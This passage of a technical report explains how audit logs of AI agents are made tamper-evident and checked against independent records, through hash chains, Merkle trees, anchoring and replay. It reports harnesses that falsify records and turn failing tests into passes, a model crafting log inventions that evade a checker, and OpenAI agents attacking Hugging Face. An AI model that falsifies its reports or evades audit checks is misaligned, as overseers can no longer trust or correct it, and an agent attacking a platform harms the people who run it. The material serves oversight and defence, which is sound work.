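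A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining hashes in pairs. The harness hashes each event into a leaf, a_i = H(0 || canon(e_i)). It then hashes each pair of neighbouring leaves into a parent, H(1 || left || right), and pairs the parents in the same way until one hash, the root, remains. The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a parent as an event.

```text
                            root8
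                 /                       \
           n1234 *                        n5678
          /       \                     /       \
       n12         n34               n56         n78 *
      /   \       /   \             /   \       /   \
    a1     a2   a3     a4        a5 *    a6   a7     a8
    |      |    |      |         |       |    |      |
    e1     e2   e3     e4        e5      e6   e7     e8
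```

The operator signs root8 in place of the chain head. To prove that e6 is in the log, it gives the clinic e6 and the three hashes with a star. The clinic then computes four values:

1. a6 = H(0 || canon(e6))
2. n56 = H(1 || a5 || a6)
3. n5678 = H(1 || n56 || n78)
4. root8 = H(1 || n1234 || n5678)

If the result equals the signed root, e6 is in the log and nobody has changed it. The clinic learns the hash n78 but not the text of the email. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million events needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. When Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events, their proofs took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

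A different kind of proof shows that events have only been added to the end of a log. If the clinic has a signed root from after e4, when the log had four events, that root is n1234. When the operator later presents root8, it also sends the hash n5678. The clinic computes H(1 || n1234 || n5678) and compares the result with root8. If the operator had edited e4 after signing n1234, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the operator couldn't find a hash for the right half that made the clinic's result match root8. One hash is enough here because four events fill exactly half the tree. If the clinic had kept the root after six events instead, it would need three hashes (n1234, n56 and n78) to rebuild both the old root and the new one.

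Browsers rely on the same two proofs. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs use Merkle trees to show that each version contains everything in earlier versions. Anyone with a signed receipt from a log can demand proof that their certificate is in it. If the log's operator cannot supply the proof, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) treats the failure as evidence of misconduct or malfunction.

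The tree can also prove that a list of search results is complete. In a variant by Crosby and Wallach, each node carries a summary of the events below it, and the hash above covers that summary. For example, the summary could be the largest amount the agent tried to pay, and an auditor could ask for every attempt above 30 euros. The right half of Ana's tree has a maximum of 20, so the auditor can skip it. The left half has a maximum of 45, which the auditor can trace down to e4. The operator cannot answer "none", because the root it signed covers the 45. However, the operator has to choose the type of summary when the log begins, and the answer covers only events that the harness wrote into the log.

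Trees reduce the work of checking a log, but they don't make forgery harder for the operator, who can build a new tree over seven events and sign its root. The protection therefore depends on somebody doing the checking. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the operator knows nobody will ever check a particular head, it can change the events under that head without risk. Their design requires every head to have some chance of being audited.

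### Anchors and witnesses

Anchoring means storing the chain head or the root with a party that the log's keeper does not control. In halo-record, Brian Kuan's logging package, an outside witness periodically stores the log's entry count and head, according to Help Net Security. Once the witness has stored "8, h_8", the operator cannot delete e7, cut off e8 or rewrite the whole log without causing a mismatch, whatever keys it holds. A witness that the operator runs itself proves integrity only to the operator. Kuan has a financial interest in this conclusion because he plans to fund his work by running a witness service, but the logic is sound.

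As Brömme explains, an anchor shows that the record existed in this form no later than the time of anchoring. It doesn't show when the event happened or whether the entry is true. An anchor also can't restore a lost log. If the operator's storage fails and there is no copy, the anchored hash proves that a log existed but doesn't reveal its contents. For the same reason, someone who finds that e4 doesn't match its anchor needs another copy to find out what e4 originally contained.

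The choice of anchor depends on whom the parties already trust. A timestamp authority signs the hash with the current time, and readers trust it not to backdate signatures. A transparency log, as in Certificate Transparency, publishes the hash in a Merkle tree that outsiders monitor. A public blockchain is a ledger held by many independent computers, so no single keeper can withdraw an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared these options and found that only the blockchain works for parties who never agreed on a trusted third party. They say a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties agree on an auditor, and a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits. Even with a blockchain, the clinic has to know which account belongs to Ana's operator.

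For a dentist appointment, a simpler arrangement might be enough. The operator could send the signed head to both Ana and the clinic as soon as the errand ends. If the operator later changed the record, either of them could use the signed head to prove it to an outsider. However, people lose phones and delete messages, so these copies may not survive.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed relying on many witnesses. A random-looking calculation based on the document's hash determines which k members of a large group have to sign it. A forger cannot pick accomplices and has to keep altering the document until the calculation selects only dishonest members. If half the group were dishonest and k were 40, that would take about a trillion attempts on average.

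### Different logs for different readers

In an equivocation attack, the operator shows the auditor a log that contains e7 and shows Ana one that doesn't. Both logs are valid chains with valid signatures. Haber and Stornetta saw that a service could prepare an entire fake chain, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. Signatures and trees do not expose the attack as long as Ana and the auditor each see only their own version. They can detect it by comparing heads, because the two logs have different heads.

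Crosby and Wallach suggest two ways to bring about this comparison. Anyone who receives a signed head can pass it on to others, which is called gossip, or the keeper can publish its heads where everyone sees the same ones. Agent Flight Recorder publishes them on the blockchain. If an operator posts two roots for the same stretch of the log, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence against the operator. An operator with two accounts could still post a different version under each, so readers need to agree on the account as well as the chain. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, instead link the histories of services that distrust each other, so that each history helps fix the order of events in the others. In Ana's case, the clinic's log could include the latest head from her agent's log, and her agent's log could include the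 clinic's.

### The exposed interval

Between two anchors, nobody outside holds a hash of the newest entries. If the operator anchors at midnight, it can remove e7 undetected any time before then. An intruder who takes over the machine can do the same, except to older entries protected by erased keys. Anchoring more often shortens the interval but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network to measure how much computation an anchor needs, then projected the price of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

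| Events per anchor | Exposed interval at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These prices assume particular fees and exchange rates, which change constantly. The assumption of one event per second fits a busy coding agent better than a personal assistant. If Ana's agent runs one errand of eight events a day, it takes almost two weeks to collect 100 events, and the record of her dentist appointment stays exposed for much of that time. At these prices, anchoring her errand alone would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on the cheaper network. The Ethereum price is hard to justify next to a fee of 20 euros. An operator with many customers could also put all their logs from the past minute under one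 Merkle root and anchor that.

The right interval between anchors depends on who is likely to alter the record. If the operator decides to hide e7 only when Ana complains three days later, it is too late even with daily anchors. But an intruder who erases the evidence within minutes can finish before the next daily anchor. An operator can also delay an anchor while it considers what to keep, so somebody has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

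### Measured costs and tamper tests

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that the median time to record an event rose from 20 microseconds with ordinary JSON logging to 48 microseconds with all protections, and the size of an event grew from 272 to 512 bytes. Preparing and signing the anchor at the end of a batch takes about another 30 milliseconds. Most of the workload was synthetic, but five recorded runs of the coding harness SWE-agent gave a similar pattern.

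They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and ran their checking program each time. The percentages are the share of positions where the program detected the change.

| Attack | Plain JSON | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
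| Swap the order of events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed a changed or deleted final event because no later entry contained its hash. The chain's figures also imply that the simulated attackers did not recompute the later hashes, since a chain without an outside reference would then have detected none of their edits and deletions. The Merkle layer's 100% detection rate likewise depends on the attacker not changing the stored hashes of the finished batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that detecting whether an intruder has deleted entries from the end of the log requires a copy on another machine.

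The design guarantees a detection rate of 100% in such a test, however many trials are run, unless the program has a bug. An edit to e4 escapes notice only if the edited event has the same hash as the original. With SHA-256, the chance of that is 1 in 2^256 for any one edit, and nobody knows a practical way to improve the odds. Where the check relies on a seal or a signature, the attacker would have to guess the key, which is about as hopeless. For an attacker who holds the key and faces no anchor, the rate is 0%, also by design. The percentage therefore depends mainly on which attackers the testers include.

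Other results from 2026 should be read the same way. Fernandez reports "100.0000%" detection for nine kinds of attack on 200 signed records, with stolen keys out of scope. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a hardened version of the OpenClaw assistant that passes all 95 of its adversarial tests, which include cutting and reordering the audit log. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, is more instructive because he states his system's limits. Its log passed tests for altered, removed and reordered entries. But a forger who rebuilds the whole chain would succeed, since anchoring is designed but not implemented, and he rates the system's protection as partial.

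These tests are still worth running because they find bugs. The gap at the final event is easy to overlook in code. In 2023, researchers published three vulnerabilities in the forward-secure sealing of systemd-journald, the standard logging service on many Linux systems, which uses changing keys much as Schneier and Kelsey proposed. The PyPI page for waxseal cites them as the reason the package ties each seal to its position in the log. An auditor would learn more from a test that gives the attacker the operator's keys and full control of the machine, then counts the changes that someone with only the public record could detect.

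### Which attackers remain

Each column in the table below adds one protection to a plain hash chain. The column for erased keys covers the case where an outside verifier holds the first key, and the column for signatures covers the case where the operator signs every head. Merkle trees are left out because they change how much work checking takes but not who can forge the record.

| Attacker | Plain hash chain | Keys erased after each entry | Operator's signature | Head anchored with an outside party |
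|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who edits e4 in the file and leaves the later hashes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone who deletes e7 and recomputes the hashes, but has no key | Not detected | Detected | Detected | Detected if the anchor came first |
| Someone who cuts off e8, but has no key | Not detected | Detected if the verifier also checks the current key | Not detected unless someone kept the later head | Detected if the anchor came first |
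| Intruder who takes over the machine and its keys after e8, then changes e4 | Not detected | Detected | Not detected if the signing key is on the machine | Detected if the anchor came first |
| Operator who rewrites the whole log | Not detected | Not detected if it kept the first key | Not detected unless someone kept an earlier head | Detected if the anchor came first |
| Operator who shows Ana and the auditor different logs | Not detected | Not detected | Detected, and provable, if they compare heads | Detected if both check the same anchor |
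| Harness, operator or intruder that writes a false entry in the first place | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

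## Detecting events that were left out or invented

Hash chains, signatures and anchors cannot detect events that the harness left out or invented. To find them, someone has to compare the log with another record of the same events, one that the harness did not write.

### Missing entries in two real logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, should leave an audit entry whenever it reads a file for an employee. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes didn't. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, anyone could produce the gap on purpose by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Korman came across the problem while testing a product that reads the log, so ordinary users had probably been causing gaps by accident. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft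 Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as an audit event that lacked the name of the file. Such an entry is of little more use than a missing one to a company that wants to know who opened a particular file, such as its salary list.

Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. When Office 365 for IT Pros made a similar request after the fix, the audit record listed the files. Pistachio warns that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log. Such an organisation would have struggled to notice the gaps, because the audit log held no second entry for comparison. Microsoft deliberately logs a read through Copilot as a Copilot event and not as an ordinary file access.

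After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had difficulty recovering the log of their actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), more carefully describes about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". They came from "some of the agent logs", which Hugging Face retrieved from an outside machine that the attacker had used as a base. Without the total number of actions, nobody can calculate what share was recovered. Hugging Face also matched the recovered actions with its own platform logs, which can confirm what happened on its systems but not what the attacker did elsewhere.

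### What one log cannot prove

Zhao's argument from two histories with the same log, introduced earlier, rests on an explicit model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge that record.
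- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.
- A complete record holds every event of its kind in the period.

A rule reads the records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two histories have the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable".

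If there is no independent record to compare a log with, a log that shows no forbidden actions could come from an agent that obeyed the policy or from one whose forbidden action the harness left out. A sound rule that reads only that log can therefore never return "supported" for the claim that the agent obeyed the policy, even if the claim is true.

Refuting the claim that an agent followed a policy takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the policy requires an approval for every email, an authentic record shows that the agent sent an email, and a complete approval log contains no approval for it. These records prove the claim false, even if many others are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any forbidden email. Zhao adds that even an independent record is not enough if the agent can bypass the point where the writer makes the record.

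Assuming that the audited party never invents actions is reasonable here, since an operator rarely has a reason to log violations that did not happen. The assumption doesn't cover approvals, however. An approval that appears only in the audited party's own log cannot support a claim, because the party could have written the same entry without anyone's approval. The assumption that the writers are independent is harder to justify, because even if a separate team runs the gateway and the agent's team can't control it, both teams answer to the same management.

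### A claim about emails in March

Zhao applies the model to a hypothetical firm whose agent summarises and emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". This is too imprecise to check, so the revised claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The firm has three records, each with a different writer: the agent's log, the authorisation server's list of grants, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

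| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which allows emails to any domain and includes an approval step | Claim undecidable, because a configuration records no emails |
| B | Three records that agree on the recipient and attachment of one email, with an approval four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy |
| C | An email to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, with no matching grant in the server's complete log | Policy violated, and claim contradicted |
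| D | An email whose log entry names no grant, from an hour for which the firm lost the server's log | This email is undecidable |
| E | Four deliveries at the gateway, but only three entries in the agent's signed log | The fourth email is undecidable |

State C settles the claim for the whole month. The chat window recorded a confirmation under the user's account, but the policy requires a grant from the server, and there was none. The user may still have intended to send the email. In state D, an auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log. Zhao treats the loss of that log as a separate finding.

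The verdict on C depends on which hour the firm lost. One grant can cover several documents, and a person may approve it well before the agent sends anything. If someone could have approved a grant for the press email during the missing hour, the server's log would be incomplete for the relevant period, and the email would be undecidable as well. Losing the grant log can therefore make a firm's violations harder to prove, so an auditor should look closely at how the loss happened.

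### Sixteen frameworks and their readers

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the framework itself writes, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators checked some other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit required public source code, so it left out closed products such as Claude Code.

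An auditor who has only the harness's record can check it for internal consistency and read it carefully. The experiment with 115 altered records, described earlier, suggests that omissions are especially hard to detect this way. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 66% of the inventions but 39% of the omissions, and the human panel detected 46% of the inventions and 35% of the omissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 49% of all altered copies, but also 20% of the untouched ones. Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations over five rounds, until Sonnet could pick the altered copy from a pair only 57.5% of the time, so cruder alterations would be easier to catch.

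They also gave two models the 28 records that aider had falsified while running, mixed with honest records from the same harness, and asked directly whether each record was faithful.

| Record | Sonnet 5 called it unfaithful | DeepSeek V4 Pro called it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| With a reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| With a sentence invented | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

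DeepSeek flagged honest records as suspicious more often than records with a missing reply. The invented sentence was probably detected because it claimed that tests had passed, although the record contained no test output.

The models also overestimated their evidence. When they explained what had gone wrong in a run, they had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether anything other than the agent's own words supported each one. Three models claimed such support for 87 to 96% of their quotations. A mechanical check of who had written each passage found it for only 41 to 69%, even though the check counted tool output that the harness itself had filed as support. The records were still useful, since the models named the fault correctly in 74 to 91% of runs. But a reader who finds the right explanation in a record may easily assume that the record proves it.

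### A second writer and a comparison in both directions

A harness has to call the model and act on something outside itself. Dai and colleagues record both activities separately from the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. Another program, in the computing environment where the agent works, logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger that the harness cannot alter. A third program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes later edits.

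A script then splits the harness's record into units, such as a passage of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. It compares them with the ledger in both directions:

1. A unit in the ledger with no counterpart in the record indicates an omission.
2. A unit in the record with no counterpart in the ledger indicates an invention or a changed entry.

The script needs a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format and a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add. The rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, and no model judges the result. When Dai and colleagues gave models the ledger along with the record, the models named faults no more accurately than they did without it, but the researchers hadn't asked them to look for alterations this way.

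The comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented sentences in the runs that aider had falsified. A stricter test used 115 altered records in five formats, from runs in which the agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The script checked one record at a time without access to the original, as an auditor would have to. It found 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 changed entries and 43 of 44 omissions, or 109 of 115 in total.

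However, the script also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness logs the output of the last tool call in a run but never sends it back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic does not contain it. Dai and colleagues then extended the exemptions after seeing the records, which left only one false alarm. Because they fitted the longer list to these records, this result is weak evidence of how many false alarms the script would raise on new ones.

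They therefore fixed all rules and exemptions before running three of the harnesses another 84 times, now with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported missing entries in 15 of those records, because SWE-agent itself had dropped tool calls. Every unaltered record failed when the script compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were strict enough to raise an alarm. Results were similar on two further harnesses, where the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations.

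Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The rules had also been corrected once already on the same formats. An operator who connects a new harness should at first expect results closer to the earlier one, with many false alarms.

### Attacks on the comparison

Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add inventions that the script would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the script checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. In Ana's log, a second entry for the 20-euro payment could pass such a check. A one-line change, which lets each ledger unit account for only one unit in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. It also caused two false alarms on 21 unaltered records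 from one harness that had previously passed.

A harness that also gives the model false information is harder to catch, because that information then enters the ledger of model traffic. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failing test results into passing ones before they reached either the model or the record. The model side of the ledger contained the same false result as the record, and a model that read the ledger accepted the result as correct. However, the environment side had logged the exit code, a number that a process returns when it ends to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and caused no false alarms in 14 control runs.

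Exit codes give only limited protection. If a harness changes the text of the last tool output and the exit code fits both versions, nothing in the ledger contradicts the change. The script also ignores the prompts in the record, because no second writer records what the user typed. If the harness inserts an entry in which Ana approves the email to her manager, a comparison like this one would miss it. To catch it, someone would need Ana's own copy of the conversation or an approval signed on her phone.

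The method also assumes that the operator who runs the ledger is honest, because a dishonest one could rewrite both the ledger and the record. The model's provider may keep its own copies of the model calls, which can be compared with the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. This is a good check when such copies exist, but it covers only what passed between the harness and the model.

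The ledger needs a manageable amount of storage, about 1.08 times the space of the records it checks. The prototype used 2.78 times because it saved a full copy whenever either of two harnesses rewrote its files. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in an environment where the second writer could observe every process and file. A personal assistant changes things at banks, clinics and mail providers, where its operator cannot install such a program, but these organisations keep their own records.

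### Ana's log against three outside records

Suppose the operator gives Ana a log with seven entries and no record of the email to her manager. She can compare it with her bank statement, the clinic's booking and the sent folder at her mail provider. She first chooses which accounts and what period to check, here the morning of the errand. She then pairs each payment, booking and email in the log with an outside entry, using a payment reference or booking number where there is one, and the amount and time otherwise. Finally, she lists the entries in the log and in the outside records that have no match.

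| Outside record | What it contains | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | 20 euros to the clinic | e6, a payment of 20 euros | Match |
| Clinic's booking | Thursday at 15:00 | e5, a booking for Thursday | Match |
| Sent folder | One email to Ana's manager | No email | One email more than the log |

The extra email proves that the log doesn't list everything sent from Ana's account that morning. As in state E of Zhao's case, this email doesn't prove that the agent sent it. Ana knows whether she wrote it herself, but her calendar app or someone else with access to the account might have sent it.

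Other records can narrow this down. If the operator's first signed chain head covers eight entries and the log now has seven, someone has removed one since. If the chain head covers seven, the harness may never have written the entry, or someone may have removed it before the operator signed. The mail provider may have recorded which app or key sent the message. The model provider's copy of the run, if there is one, would show whether the model produced a call to send an email or a script that sends one, though Ana would probably need the operator's help to get it.

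Suppose a rule allows the agent to email only people whom Ana has told it to contact. If the mail provider identifies the agent as the sender, and Ana's copy of the conversation is complete and contains no instruction to contact the recipient, this email alone shows that the agent broke the rule, whatever the rest of the log contains. But if her copy is missing a few messages, the instruction could be in one of them, so the case is undecidable, as in state D.

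The two matches do not show that the record is complete. The bank statement confirms that 20 euros reached the clinic, but the spending limit blocked the 45-euro request in e4 before it reached the bank. If the harness had also left out e4, all three comparisons would have looked the same. They would not show the calendar query in e2 either. To detect a missing e4, Ana would need a record from the program that enforces the limit, or a ledger of the model's replies.

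Even if the sent folder had matched the log, that would have been weak evidence that the agent sent no other emails. An agent with full access to the mailbox can delete a sent message, and some programs send mail without saving a copy in the sent folder. The provider's delivery log would be better evidence, but only for emails sent from this account. If Ana and the clinic disagree about the booking, the clinic's entry is no longer an independent record, because the clinic has an interest in the outcome.

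Conversely, if the log contains e6 but the bank statement shows no payment, the harness may have invented the entry. More often, the payment is still pending, or the bank has listed it under another date. Ana would soon ignore a program that raised an alarm at every such delay, so it should wait until the bank has had time to process the payment.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the set-up and is easy to remove in advance. Zhao recommends that the firm's gateway record which client sent each email and that the agent's log carry a shared identifier for every send. Ana could do the equivalent by giving the agent its own key at the mail provider instead of her password. The provider could then tell the agent's emails from hers, and an email sent with that key but missing from the log would suggest that the problem was on the agent's side.

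## Rebuilding past states by replaying the event log

Even an accurate log lists only events, but many questions are about how things stood at a given moment. For example, the operator may want to know how much of Ana's 30 euros was left when the agent tried to pay 45. No entry contains that figure, so someone has to compute it.

### The state after each event

Event sourcing means storing every change as an event and computing the current state from the events. *In Pursuit of Total Reproducibility* (2025) compares this to a bank account, whose balance is the sum of all its transactions. For an event log, the calculation is:

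s_i = f(s_{i−1}, e_i)

Here s_i is the state after event i, and f is a fixed set of rules for updating it. Programmers call this a fold because it goes through the list one event at a time and produces a single result. Ana's errand needs four rules. Her permission sets the allowance, a confirmed booking replaces the appointment, a completed payment moves its amount from the allowance to the money spent, and a sent email adds one to the count. All other events leave the state unchanged.

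| After | Appointment | Money spent | Allowance left | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (s_0) | Old date | 0 euros | None yet | 0 |
| e1, Ana's request | Old date | 0 euros | 30 euros | 0 |
| e2, calendar read | Old date | 0 euros | 30 euros | 0 |
| e3, clinic's prices | Old date | 0 euros | 30 euros | 0 |
| e4, refused payment | Old date | 0 euros | 30 euros | 0 |
| e5, booking | Thursday 15:00 | 0 euros | 30 euros | 0 |
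| e6, payment | Thursday 15:00 | 20 euros | 10 euros | 0 |
| e7, email to manager | Thursday 15:00 | 20 euros | 10 euros | 1 |
| e8, closing report | Thursday 15:00 | 20 euros | 10 euros | 1 |

The agent therefore had the full 30 euros left when it tried to pay 45. The events don't give the date of the old appointment, so the starting state has to include it. Half the events, including e4, change nothing in the table. If the operator kept only the latest state, nobody could tell from it that the agent had tried to overspend.

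### Projections, snapshots and corrections

The table is a projection, a view that a program computes from the log using a set of rules. Different rules give different projections of the same events. For example, the operator might count refused payments per customer, and Ana's count would go from zero to one at e4. If a rule has a bug, a developer can fix it and recompute the view without changing the log. The operator can also add a projection in November and compute it from October's events, as long as the harness recorded the necessary fields.

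Recomputing from the first event takes longer as the log grows, so many systems save snapshots, which are copies of the state at known positions in the log. With a snapshot from after e6, a program only has to process e7 and e8. But a snapshot can be wrong, and an auditor who starts from one will inherit its errors. The operator should store each snapshot with the chain hash from the same position, and the auditor should recompute at least some snapshots from the first event.

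The operator corrects an entry by adding an event. Suppose Ana's bank statement shows that the clinic took 22 euros, not 20. Editing e6 would break the hash chain, so the operator appends an event e9 that refers to e6 and adds the missing 2 euros. After e9, the projection shows 22 euros spent and 8 left, while the state after e6 still shows 20 spent. Both figures are useful because Ana paid 22 euros, but the agent's system had 20 on record when it wrote its closing report.

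*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to undoing an agent's work. When someone rewinds an agent, the paper's runtime adds a record of the rewind to the log. The retracted messages stay in the log, but the runtime leaves them out of the model's next input.

### Three operations called replay

| Operation | What the program does | What it needs | What it can reveal |
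|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check | Recomputes the hash chain | The stored bytes and a trusted chain head | Entries that someone has changed |
| State rebuild | Applies the rules f to each event | Readable events, the rules and the starting state | A stored state that does not follow from the log |
| Re-execution | Runs the harness's code again and feeds it the recorded responses | The old code and settings, and every response from the model and the tools | What the model was told at each step, and code that no longer behaves as it did |

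People use "replay" for all three, so a vendor's claim that its logs are replayable could mean any of them. Re-execution is the most demanding, but it can reveal something the others can't. A state rebuild shows that Ana's allowance was 30 euros before e4, but not whether the harness had told the model about the limit. If the harness stored only the model's replies, the operator can re-execute the run up to e4 and read the prompt the code produces. A prompt that doesn't mention the limit would point to a fault in the harness.

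A prompt rebuilt from the log may not exactly match the original, because L3M adds a few notes to each request, depending on the model, and doesn't log them. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a request exactly takes the log, those notes, and the version of the software that formatted the request.

### Re-running Ana's errand

Suppose the operator re-executes the errand three months later. A replay program stands between the harness and everything outside it.

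1. The operator starts the same version of the harness with the same settings and starting state, and gives it Ana's request from e1.
2. The harness prepares its first request to the model. The replay program intercepts the request, computes its hash and looks for a recorded response with that hash.
3. It returns the recorded response, which asks for Ana's calendar. Nobody calls the model.
4. The harness tries to read the calendar. The replay program hashes the tool's name and arguments, and returns the free times recorded in e2.
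5. The run continues this way through the clinic's prices and the refusal in e4. When the harness tries to book Thursday, pay 20 euros and email the manager, the replay program returns the recorded confirmations. The clinic gets no second payment and the manager no second email.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime in which the hash of a model request covers the system message, the user's messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. Changing any of these changes the hash, and the lookup fails.

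The current time can cause such a change. Ana asked for an appointment "next week", so the harness probably includes today's date in the prompt. If the harness read the real clock during a replay in January, the prompt would differ from October's. The replay program therefore has to supply the recorded time, along with any recorded random values, such as a payment reference the harness generated. If the harness queries the calendar and the clinic in parallel, the log also has to preserve the order in which the answers arrived, because that order can affect the next prompt.

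When an agent makes the same request twice, the request's hash alone doesn't identify which recorded response to replay. The clinic might quote 20 euros the first time and 25 the second, and both responses would have the same request hash. SymTrace, the replay system in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this ambiguity by checking both the content of a request and its position in the run.

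Replaying a recorded confirmation also doesn't recreate the action it confirms. If the operator re-executes the errand in a test environment, the harness receives the confirmation from e5, but the test clinic's calendar contains no booking. This doesn't matter while every response comes from the log, but if the run switches to live tools after e5 and the agent looks up its booking, it won't find one. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's files along with its recorded context, so that the two match when the agent continues from an earlier point. It can't undo network requests or changes at outside services, though it avoids triggering them again.

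### Why the model does not run again

Giving the model Ana's request again would be simpler than replaying the log, but it would produce a new run. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs by groups of agents on web tasks and restarted each task three times, with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The same failure returned in 68% of attempts. They also restarted 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. An investigator who reran Ana's errand might see the agent book Thursday straight away and could wrongly conclude that it had never tried to pay 45 euros.

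SymTrace replays a run up to the step that failed, then lets the model and tools continue live. All the replayed steps matched the originals, which is expected because any mismatch stops the replay. The original failure returned in 81% of attempts. It didn't always return, mainly because the failing step itself ran live. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one because it had received too many requests. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgments confirmed five errors and left three cases uncertain. SymTrace reproduced the original failure more often than a restart did, by about 10 percentage points when it could replay only two or three steps and by 26 points when it could replay nine or more.

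### Strict and permissive replay

A replay program needs a rule for requests that match no recorded response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a list of prepared responses is not enough if the agent makes different requests. Strict replay stops at the first divergence and reports where it occurred. SymTrace doesn't search further down the log for a matching response, because a later match could hide the divergence.

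In ActiveGraph, permissive replay is the default when someone loads a run. The runtime uses recorded responses where the hashes match, makes new calls where they don't, and adds the results as new events. This suits a developer who has edited one prompt and wants to keep the unaffected work, but it is dangerous for Ana's payment. If a new version of the harness added a currency field to the payment request, the request's hash would no longer match e6, and permissive replay could pay the clinic again. The operator should run any replay on a machine that has no access to the keys for payments and email.

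An auditor needs strict replay, with any other kind of replay clearly labeled. *PACE* (2026), a security system for agents, counts a replay as successful only if all deterministic fields match. It also has a mode that calls the models again, but reports the result separately as a non-deterministic replication.

### ActiveGraph and its determinism contract

In ActiveGraph, the event log is the source of truth. The runtime computes the agent's working state, a graph of objects and relations, from the log. Developers write functions called behaviours, which react to changes in the graph and produce new events. Some behaviours call a model or a tool.

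Replay works only if a behaviour does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs and responses. Nakajima's determinism contract therefore sets three rules:

- A behaviour must not read the clock, generate random values or create random identifiers itself. It gets the time from the event and identifiers from the runtime.
- It must not read or write anything outside the framework's own functions for calling models and tools.
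- It must not depend on shared variables that can change between one call and the next.

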